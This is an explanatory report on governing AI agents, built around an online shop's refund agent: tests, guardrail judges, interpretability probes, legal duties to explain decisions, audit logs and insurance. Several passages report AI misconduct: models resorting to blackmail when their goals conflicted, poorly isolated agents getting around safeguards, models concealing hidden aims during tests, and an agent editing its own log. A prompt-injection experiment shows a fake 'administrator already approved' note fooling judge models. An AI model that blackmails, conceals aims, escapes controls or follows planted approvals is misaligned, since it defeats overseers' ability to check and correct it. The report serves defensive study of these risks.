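Controlling an agent's behaviour can stand in for understanding it when a company can limit the damage the agent could do and test it on cases like those it will handle. An agent that grants refunds for an online shop usually meets both conditions. Control is a weaker substitute when someone needs to know that a model has no hidden aims, because a model that conceals an aim during a test gives the same answers as a model without one.

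Control of behaviour here means the tests a company runs before it uses an agent, together with the guardrails and limits it applies afterwards. Neither requires anyone to explain the model's computation.

### What doctors do without explanations

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before anyone understood how it works. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise patients' moods for over fifty years, although its mechanism is still uncertain. They trust both because of the drugs' measured effects.

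Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A, which many had expected to protect them. The trial stopped early because they developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group.

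When knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful testing can be a better guide than a good explanation. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026), a study of AI in international politics, offers drug regulation as a model for governing AI that nobody can fully explain. Drug regulators rely on clinical trials, phased approval, monitoring after a drug goes on sale, and compensation for people it harms, without requiring a complete causal account of how the drug works.

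A company can appeal to the example of medicine only if it tests the agents it uses. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, so the testing that stands in for an explanation is severe. By contrast, Staufer and colleagues found no published safety tests by the maker for most of the agents they examined.

A drug is also more stable than an agent. Aspirin's chemistry stays the same and it faces no adversary, whereas a supplier can replace the model behind an agent, and an attacker can keep rewriting an invoice until it fools the agent. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, raise a similar objection to comparisons with aircraft and medical devices. Engineers know fairly well how those products fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. The most advanced AI models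 do not yet have such limits. A company that follows the medical example therefore has to include hostile inputs in its tests and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

### A double standard for machines?

Companies already rely on people whose decisions they cannot fully explain. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it, then give a respectable financial reason for the decision. The paper also cites research suggesting that prejudicial publicity affects trained judges about as much as it affects jurors.

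Zerilli and his co-authors object to demands for a machine's inner workings when a person in the same job would only have to give reasons, but they do not oppose explanations. In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that the kind of reasons people ordinarily give will often be enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, provided those reasons track the system's behaviour. If the refund agent's stated reason for refusing a claim is that the order is 45 days old and the limit is 30, the shop can change the order date to 20 days ago and see whether the agent now approves the claim.

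Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the 2019 argument to two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

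People seem to overestimate how well they understand one another's decisions. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think this is why people demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. That would explain the double standard but not justify it. Still, even if people and machines were equally opaque, a company might have better grounds for trusting its employees.

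### How an agent differs from an employee

One of those grounds is that employees share some of the company's motives. A clerk who wants to keep her job has a reason not to refund the same order twice, even if no rule forbids it. She has probably been a customer too, and can tell when a literal reading of the policy would be absurd. An agent may behave as if it had such motives, but the company's only evidence that it will keep doing so is how it has behaved in tests and at work.

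Shared motives sometimes fail, so companies set spending limits and require a second signature on large payments. Such controls can carry over to agents. Seth and Sankarapu cite tests in which models whose goals conflicted with the company's resorted to blackmail, and report that controls for escalating the conflict reduced this substantially. The researcher who tested those controls had adapted them from measures against disloyal employees. Seth and Sankarapu object that the controls leave the underlying tendency in place. A second signature doesn't remove an employee's underlying tendencies either, but companies still find it worthwhile.

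Agents also differ from employees in liability. An employee who steals can be dismissed, sued or prosecuted, and knowing this deters some theft. An agent has no savings to lose and can't go to prison, so any deterrent has to work on the people who build, choose and configure it. A company therefore gains little from holding "the agent" responsible.

The most important difference for guardrails is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a new refund form is confusing and each of 100 clerks independently has a 1% chance of misreading it, on average one clerk will get it wrong, and that clerk's refunds will look odd beside everyone else's. If the shop instead runs 100 copies of one model, and the model has a 1% chance of misreading the form, the average number of mistaken copies is still one. But usually no copy misreads the form, and occasionally all 100 do, which leaves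 no correct refunds to compare with the wrong ones. The contrast is less stark in practice, because copies' outputs vary between runs and clerks share some misconceptions.

The same problem limits the value of a second judge. Suppose two model judges each miss 15% of violations, and the gate blocks an action if either of them objects. If their errors are independent, both miss the same violation only 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%, of the time. If they miss exactly the same violations, the pair still misses 15%, and the second judge adds nothing. Ray gives the general bounds for two judges with miss rates β₁ and β₂:

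max(0, β₁ + β₂ − 1) ≤ share of violations that both miss ≤ min(β₁, β₂)

The individual miss rates don't determine where in this range a pair of judges falls, so a company has to run both judges on the same violations and count how many both miss.

Buying the judges from different suppliers may not make their errors independent. Ray found that judges from seven suppliers agreed more with one another than with the correct labels. The models may share blind spots, or the labels may have been an unfair test, because some of the planted instructions looked harmless without their context.

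Uniformity also has an advantage. By testing one copy, the company can learn something about every other copy, whereas testing one clerk doesn't show how the other 99 will behave. The company can also correct all the copies on the same day.

### What behavioural tests can establish

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on 3,000 realistic cases and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the shop can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. It would need about three million clean tests to be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million. The 3,000-case test is affordable and probably good enough for $40 refunds, but even three million clean tests might not be enough if an error could kill someone.

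Both calculations assume that the test cases resemble the agent's real work. Tran mentions image classifiers that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. Such a classifier would score well if every wolf in the test photographs stood in snow. A refund agent could similarly rely on a customer's spelling as a sign of fraud. The shop can check this by submitting the same claim in polished and in broken English, but only if someone thinks of it. Insight into the model could help the shop choose which cues to test.

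Seth and Sankarapu's main argument concerns a harder case, in which the model behaves well during tests because it is hiding something. They distinguish claims that behavioural evidence can support from claims that it cannot. The examples in the table are this report's own.

| Type of claim | Example for a refund agent | Is behavioural evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or error | It treats polished and misspelled claims alike | Yes |
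| Presence of an ability | It can read a photographed receipt | Yes |
| Absence of a hidden objective | It has no aim that it conceals during tests | No |
| Absence of deception | It never deliberately misleads anyone | No |

The likelihood ratio introduced earlier for guardrails makes the argument precise. A test result is evidence about hidden aims only if it is more or less probable for a model that conceals its aim than for an honest one. If the concealing model passes every test that the honest model passes, the ratio is 1, and even a thousand passes do not change the odds that a model is honest.

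This extreme case assumes perfect concealment. If a model hides its aim badly, it will sometimes reveal it, so tests do provide evidence. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if ordinary evaluations began to detect hidden objectives routinely before release. They also accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims with moderate stakes. They object that regulators now ask for much stronger assurances but accept the same kind of evidence for them.

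### Which objections reach a refund agent

Suppose the refund agent has a hidden aim, but a gate caps its refunds at $5,000 a day, it has no other way to move money, and someone checks the accounts every week. Whatever its aim, the agent can give away at most $35,000 before anyone notices. The shop doesn't need to examine the model to decide whether it could bear that loss. The cap doesn't limit what the agent tells customers, so the shop needs a separate check for false promises.

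Seth and Sankarapu discuss this approach, which researchers call AI control, and reply that it addresses a different question from understanding the model. Control limits the risk as long as the safeguards hold, while evidence from inside the model would limit the risk as long as the model has some property, such as having no hidden objective. For the shop, knowing that the safeguards hold is usually enough, because it needs to know how much money it could lose, and the cap limits that amount.

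The argument about hidden objectives matters much more for highly capable models. Such a model might get around the safeguards, as poorly isolated agents have already done in several laboratories' tests. It might also do harm that nobody can undo or put a price on. A weekly check of the accounts then gives little reassurance, and a developer has a stronger reason to want evidence about the model itself.

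A different objection does apply to ordinary businesses. Some researchers want high-stakes decisions to use only models simple enough for people to read, such as short lists of rules or points. According to Tran, they consider it indefensible to give up transparency for a small gain in accuracy in health care or criminal justice. They also distrust explanations that a second program produces for an opaque model, because an explanation simple enough to follow may leave out what drove the decision.

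A well-known medical example supports them. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. The most accurate model, a neural network, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the data because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go without intensive care would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it.

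The reply is that the network correctly predicted deaths under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to choose the care. Careful testing for that use could also have revealed the problem. The shop could make a similar mistake. If its staff have always refunded long-standing customers, those customers will have no record of disputing refusals, and a model might predict that refusing them is safe.

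A readable model would make this error easier to spot, and the shop can use one for the most important part of the job. Ordinary code can decide whether the order is recent enough and the amount small enough for a refund, leaving the language model to read the customer's message, find the order and write the reply. The language model can still misread the message, but the shop can inspect the refund rule itself. This doesn't work when the decision depends on judgement, such as whether a photograph shows real damage.

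In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) go further and argue that developers should build models whose internal workings auditors can inspect. They point out that training a model on its outputs can improve what it does without showing whether its internal reasoning is safe. Their argument applies more to developers than to the shop, which buys a finished model and can't redesign it.

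The shop should also be careful about demanding explanations it cannot check. Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts that fail under close examination. Their example is SHAP, a popular method for scoring how much each input contributed to a decision. Someone can manipulate SHAP to credit harmless inputs when the decision actually depends on a sensitive one, such as race.

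### When extra information helps

A guardrail can use evidence from both the model's behaviour and its internals. Ray's theory shows exactly when another source of information improves a guardrail's decisions.

Let *I* be the information a guard has now, and let roc*ᵢ*(β) be the lowest false-block rate it could achieve with *I* while missing at most a share β of violations. Now give it *I*′, which contains everything in *I* and something more. Ray's result is that, for every β,

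roc*ᵢ*′(β) ≤ roc*ᵢ*(β)

The extra information can't make the best possible result worse, because an ideal guard could always ignore it and decide as before.

Whether it makes the result better depends on the likelihood ratio. If *x* is what the guard already receives and *e* is the extra evidence, then

Λ(*x*, *e*) = Λ(*x*) × P(*e* given *x* and a violation) / P(*e* given *x* and a permitted action)

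If the fraction is 1 for every possible *e*, the evidence is useless. For example, knowing the day of the week probably doesn't help determine whether a payment is legitimate.

Suppose that 80% of forbidden payments and 20% of permitted ones have unusual wording. A guard that blocks all unusual wording misses 20% of forbidden payments and wrongly blocks 20% of permitted ones. Now suppose the guard also has a record of whether each payment was requested by an employee or by text in a document. Whatever the wording, documents are the source of 90% of forbidden payments and 10% of permitted ones. If the guard instead blocks every payment requested by a document, both error rates fall to 10%.

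At that setting, the wording no longer helps, although it still differs between forbidden and permitted payments. It would help a firm willing to miss 28% of violations, which could block only the unusually worded requests from documents, with a false-block rate of 2%. If the firm knew only the source, it could do no better than block four-fifths of the requests from documents at random, with a false-block rate of 8%. The value of information therefore depends on what information the guard already has and on the guard's setting.

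### A test of whether a judge uses the source

Ray also tested whether real judges use this kind of information. He took 123 tool calls from the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark for planted instructions, and presented each one in two versions. Both versions contained the same call, the same instruction behind it and the same unrelated text. In one version, the instruction came from the user and the unrelated text from a tool's output. In the other, Ray swapped the sources.

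The test's policy lets only the user authorise an action, so it permits the call in the first version and forbids it in the second. A judge that looks only at the call can't tell the two versions apart. Ray measured each judge's concordance, the share of pairs in which it gave the forbidden version the higher risk score, with ties counting as half.

| Size of judge | Forbidden version scored higher | Tied | Permitted version scored higher | Concordance |
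|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0 | 123 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | 0.561 |
| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | 0.967 |

All three judges received the information they needed, but only the largest used it reliably. The smallest did no better than a judge without the source.

Concordance measures only whether the forbidden version scored higher than the permitted one, so the 7-billion-parameter model's score doesn't mean that it would stop 97% of planted instructions. A judge that rated every permitted version 0.20 and every forbidden one 0.21 would have perfect concordance, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would allow them all. The pairs are also artificial, and real conversations rarely state the source of each text so clearly. But the method is easy to copy. A company could take a hundred of its agent's own actions, swap the source of the instruction, and check whether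 its guard's decisions change.

### Why more text can make a judge worse

Ray's guarantee applies to an ideal rule, which gives every piece of evidence its correct weight. It does not extend to a language model, because any text the model receives can change its score, including text that an ideal rule would ignore. Ray notes that more context may therefore help or hurt a judge that always uses the same prompt.

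In another experiment, he added a 16-token note to each of 35 planted instructions, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, and left the instructions themselves unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, the miss rate of Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 23% to 80%. Eight of the eleven judges he tested clearly got worse, by 20 to 60 percentage points. For the other three, including two Claude models that missed slightly fewer violations with the note, the change could have been due to chance.

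Most of the judges treated this note as permission, although an ideal rule that accounted for attackers' use of it would have treated it as a warning sign. This is a good reason to withhold the agent's own account of its actions from a judge, as Anthropic does in auto mode, even though that account sometimes contains the evidence that would expose a mistake. A company can compare judges with and without the account on its own cases, including some in which the added text is meant to mislead.

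### Partial insight as one more piece of evidence

There is a middle position between ignoring a model's internals and waiting for a full explanation of them. Seth and Sankarapu describe a "pragmatic turn" in interpretability research, which they associate with Neel Nanda and other researchers at Google DeepMind. These researchers have moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to using methods that help with a particular task. Seth and Sankarapu cite results in which sparse autoencoders, networks used to find readable features, did worse than simple probes on practical tasks.

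A probe is worth adding to a guardrail if it helps separate violations from permitted actions better than the guardrail could with the information it already has. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in test scenarios while flagging 1% of honest ones.

Take the earlier guard that catches 85% of violations and wrongly blocks 9% of permitted calls, so that only about 1 block in 22 is right when one call in 200 is a violation. Suppose the company also had a probe that caught 95% of the same violations and flagged 1% of permitted calls. If the two made independent errors, a call that both flagged would have odds of being a violation of

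(1/199) × (85/9) × (95/1) ≈ 4.5

or about 4.5 to 1, which means that roughly 8 in 10 such calls would be violations. Neither the guard nor the probe explains why the agent proposed the call.

The cited probes would probably not do this well for the refund agent. They detect deception, and an agent that refunds the wrong order by mistake isn't deceiving anyone. A company that rents its model would also depend on the supplier to run the probes.

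Critics of the pragmatic approach have reason to want more than useful correlations, because a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies deception in the test scenarios and fail when the scenario changes. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose that developers support a claim about a model with three kinds of evidence. A probe would show that the relevant information is present. Changing the model's activations would show whether it uses that information. Comparing the model before and after safety training would show whether training produced the pattern. Outside auditors would repeat all three tests on a secure machine and publish the result even if the claim failed.

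The proposal is untested. Seth and Sankarapu think auditors could do the first two checks today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet on those with more than 400 billion. They concede that no single check is decisive, since a probe can give the same result every time and still be wrong about the model. But they argue that agreement among the three would be stronger evidence than any one alone. If such checks turn out not to be reproducible, they think regulators should ask developers to prove less.

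There is some evidence that access to a model's internals helps researchers find hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu cite an exercise in which researchers gave a model a secret objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams with interpretability tools did much better than one that had neither the tools nor access to the data, so it is unclear how much of their advantage came from looking inside the model.

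## What must a company be able to explain when an agent decides?

A company usually has to show what its agent did and give a sound reason for the result. No law or official guidance discussed below requires a full account of the computation inside a language model. But for some decisions about people, such as refusing credit, the company must give the reason that actually produced the decision. A company can rarely prove which reason produced a language model's decision, which is a strong argument for letting ordinary code or a simple scoring model make such decisions.

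### Three meanings of "explain"

Suppose an online shop's agent refuses a refund and the customer wants to know why. The shop could try to explain the model by tracing the computation that turned the customer's message into a refusal. It could justify the decision by pointing to the facts and the rule that support it, such as an order that is 45 days old and a 30-day limit on refunds. Or it could reconstruct the event by showing which message the agent received, which records it read and what it did next.

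A company can succeed at one of these and fail at another. If the agent refused because of the customer's poor spelling, but the order was also too old, the shop could justify the refusal even though the agent's reason was bad. If the log is complete but no rule supports the refusal, the shop can reconstruct what happened but not justify it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, classifies a stated reason that doesn't match the model's computation as a failure of transparency, and a missing audit trail as a failure of governance.

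| Legal duty or guidance | Whom it concerns | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Companies that let software alone make significant decisions about people | Justifying the decision by the principles actually applied |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | Makers and users of high-risk AI | Reconstructing events from logs |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI | Explaining the system well enough for a person to oversee it |
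| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Users of high-risk AI | Justifying the decision and stating the AI's part in it |
| US credit rules (Regulation B) | Lenders | Justifying a refusal by its specific main reasons |
| US bank guidance on models (April 2026) | Mainly large banks | Explaining and testing a model, but not generative AI |
| Negligence, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Companies whose chatbots misinform customers | Reconstructing what the chatbot wrote and showing reasonable care |

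### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes on its own when they affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. Someone subject to such a decision can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on what that phrase means is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

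A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", yet the score it sent her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled this explanation inadequate. When she tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. The Vienna court's expert wanted a long list of disclosures, including the formula, the value the woman received for each factor, and other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

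The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is short and clear enough to understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that she would have passed if her debts had been €2,000 lower. The Court added that the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

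The word "actually" creates a difficulty for agents because a language model's account of its own decision is unreliable evidence of what drove it, even though the model can always produce a tidy reason for a refusal. The case concerned a credit score, so the Court did not consider how a company could establish which principles a language model had applied. The most practical method seems to be changing the applicant's data and running the decision again, which would also produce the kind of explanation the Court suggested.

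A company can't avoid the duty simply by declaring its method a trade secret. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The company must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A company that rents its model therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to provide evidence to a court or regulator.

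A refused $40 refund may not be significant enough for these rules to apply. The Court did not discuss how large an effect has to be, although the contract in the case was also small.

### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classifies as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness or screening job applicants. An ordinary refund agent is not classified as high-risk, but it still has to comply with the Act's transparency rules for AI that deals directly with people. According to Reed Smith, those rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

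Four articles matter most for explanation:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life.
- Article 14 requires its maker to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It specifically mentions the risk of automation bias.
- Article 26 covers the deployer, which is the company that uses the system. It must follow the maker's instructions, give oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must also tell them so.
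- Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, in the wording that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces. These must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision based on a high-risk system's output. A lender can't avoid it by having an employee click "approve". An approver's name in the log also doesn't prove that the company met its oversight duties, since people often approve harmful actions when they see only a brief prompt.

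Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough. A customer can often sue years after a decision, so a company has a reason to keep records of contested decisions for longer, within the limits of privacy law.

All four articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July, moved Articles 12, 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring. The date is now 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

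The date for Article 86 is less clear. It belongs to a different chapter, which the amended timetable does not postpone, so on a literal reading people have had this right since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the main duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can use the right yet. That argument does little for a European lender whose decisions are made by software alone, because the GDPR already requires an explanation.

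### Refusing credit in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must either state its specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet the required score or its internal standards. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

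A decision made by a simple points system is easy to explain. Suppose an applicant needs 60 points for a loan and gets 47. Under the commentary, the lender may explain the refusal by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts compared with income | 10 | 22 | 12 |
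| Payment history | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| Years in current job | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Savings | 13 | 8 | None |
| Total | 47 | 61 | |

The lender can give debts and payment history as the main reasons, and anyone with the table can check the arithmetic.

Now suppose a language model reads the application, refuses it and writes "high debts". The reason has the right form, but the lender can't confirm from the text that debts caused the refusal. The lender could lower the debt figure and run the application again, but one run proves little because the model's output varies. The lender would have to repeat the test many times for each factor that might have mattered, and do so for each refused applicant.

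### When a rule or a readable model should decide

A company should therefore not let the language model make the decision when three conditions hold: the company can write down the criteria in advance, the decision matters to someone who may challenge it, and the law or fairness requires the same standard for everyone. Credit decisions usually meet all three. The language model can still collect documents, answer questions and draft the letter. If it reads the applicant's income from a payslip, the system should store that figure and show it to the applicant, because even a correct formula gives a wrong answer if the model misread the payslip.

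A rule can be readable and still be unfair. For example, a refund limit that runs from the day of dispatch gives customers less time to ask for a refund if their parcels arrive late. But these customers can see what is wrong with the rule and object to it, and the shop can change it in one place.

When a decision needs judgement, as with a photograph of a damaged item, a language model can give a first opinion. If the customer objects, an employee should look at the photograph and decide again, and the shop can then give the employee's reasons as its own.

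### What American bank supervisors expect

Banks have long had to deal with a version of the harder question, how a model works. From 2011, American banks followed SR 11-7, guidance on the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2, according to American Banker.

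Under the new guidance, a bank should still check whether a model's design is sound and compare its results with what happens. But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. So it doesn't cover the language model in a bank's agent or a simple cap on the agent's payments, although it would cover a statistical credit score that the agent looks up. The guidance is not enforceable, and the OCC states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it.

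The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, its considerations include whether a bank keeps records sufficient to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, and whether it can suspend the system and reverse the harm it does. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that examiners may also consider the bank's ability "to explain or trace outputs". The word "or" matters because a bank can often trace an output that nobody can explain.

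The framework has four illustrative levels of risk, based on what an agent can do and how much autonomy it has. A simple agent that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. For the more consequential uses, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Steptoe also notes that testing a system once may not be enough if its supplier later changes the model or someone changes its instructions.

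The OCC states that the framework creates no new requirements. But examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), so a bank has good reason to prepare. American regulators were already asking whether banks could clearly track and audit their agents' decisions, Reuters reported in October (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). Regulation B still applies, whatever technology the lender uses.

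### Liability without an explanation

A company can also be liable for what its software tells a customer, even if nobody knows why the software produced the statement. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned a chatbot conversation from November 2022. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had just died, and the airline's chatbot wrote that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow the discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

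The airline argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one page was accurate and another was not. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, so it had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

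The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small. But the reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked. Moffatt won with a screenshot and the airline's policy, and explaining how the model produced its answer would not have made the answer correct. Evidence that a company tested its chatbot, or used a guardrail to compare answers with the written policy, might help it argue that it had taken reasonable care.

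### The record of a refused refund

A log is most useful if the company decides what to keep before a dispute arises. Suppose the shop refunds any order within 30 days of delivery. On 5 April, a customer asks for $40 back for a pair of headphones. The agent refuses because the parcel arrived on 2 March, 34 days earlier. The customer objects that it arrived on 10 March, 26 days earlier. The shop would need the following record.

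| What to keep | What it contains in this case |
|---|---|
| Input | The customer's messages and attachments, exactly as the agent received them |
| Policy and software versions | The refund policy in force on 5 April, the agent's instructions, and the versions of the model and harness |
| Data read | The order record, with a dispatch date of 2 March and no delivery date |
| Tool calls | One search of the order database, with its time and result, and no request to the delivery company |
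| Guardrail verdicts | A check on the final answer that found "2 March" in the order record and allowed the reply |
| Approver | Nobody, because the shop reviews only refusals above $100 |
| Outcome | The exact reply the customer received, and any later correction |

This record settles the dispute. The agent mistook the dispatch date for the delivery date, and the guardrail missed the error because it checked only that the date appeared in the order record. The delivery company confirms delivery on 10 March, so the shop pays. The shop can apologise for using the wrong date without knowing anything about the model's activations.

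The record still can't show why the agent used that date. The model may have confused the two fields or assumed that parcels arrive the same day. Something in the customer's message may also have made a refusal more likely. If the supplier provides the agent's written reasoning, the shop should keep it as a clue, but it may leave out the real cause.

The shop can learn more by replaying the case many times with and without the correct delivery date, as in the earlier example of the double payment. If the agent still often refuses when it has the date, something else also leads to refusals, and the shop would mislead the customer by blaming the date alone. Either way, it would be better to have ordinary code fetch the delivery date and count the days.

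The agent must not be able to change this record. An opinion piece in the Observer compares the problem with the collapse of Barings, a British bank, in 1995. Nick Leeson ran the bank's trading in Singapore and also controlled the office that recorded and settled his trades, which helped him conceal losses of about £827 million. An agent that can edit its own log creates the same weakness, whether it edits the log deliberately or while tidying up files. The harness should write the log to a place the agent has no permission to change. The harness can record only the actions it handles, so the shop also needs records from the bank or the operating system to reveal any others.

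The record will also contain customers' personal data. The shop should limit who can read the record and should delete it when the period for disputes has passed.

### What Singapore and NIST recommend

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends four things to companies that deploy agents:

- assess the risks in advance and limit them, for example by restricting the agent's tools and data
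- make named people accountable, and decide which actions need their approval
- use technical controls, test the agent before use and monitor it afterwards
- tell users what the agent can do and train them to use it responsibly

Under the framework, the company would name a manager who answers for the refund agent's mistakes and tell customers how to reach a person. The framework relies more on limits and responsibility than on knowledge of the model's internals.

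In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also publishes voluntary guidance. Its general framework for managing AI risk and a companion document on generative AI describe good practice but don't set rules specifically for agents. In early 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure agents and published a concept paper on how to identify them and control what they may do. These are early steps, and deployers have no NIST standard for agents to comply with yet. The work on identity still matters for the action record because, if ten agents share one login, a company can tell from the log that one of them paid a refund, but not which one or on whose authority.

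### Independent audits and insurance

An outside auditor can check whether a company's controls exist and work, which customers and insurers usually can't do themselves. Companies including JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft contributed to AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. According to the Observer, independent auditors verify compliance with the standard, and insurers have begun to write policies that rely on it. This is evidence that the standard is being used, but the article gives no figures for audited companies, policies or paid claims, so it doesn't show whether certified agents cause fewer losses than others.

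Demand for such insurance may grow. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT saying that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies left significant gaps. The percentage makes the increase look larger than it was, because there were few such lawsuits in 2021.

Insurance can also change how companies behave. Insurers required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) for cover against cyberattacks, and companies adopted it to stay insured. The Observer article predicts something similar for agents, but insurers need data on losses to set a price. Banks have pooled anonymous records of their operational losses since 2002, and their database now holds more than a million events. Companies that use agents have no comparable source, and each has a reason not to disclose its own failures.

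A certificate, like any one-off test, can go out of date, because the supplier may replace the model the following month. It may also cover the supplier's product but not the permissions and tools the buyer gives the agent. A refund agent that passed its audit with a $50 limit poses a different risk if the shop raises the limit to $5,000. The buyer should therefore ask what the auditor tested and when. The Observer article also suggests contract terms that would give the buyer access to evidence after an incident and the right to suspend the agent while the supplier fixes a problem.
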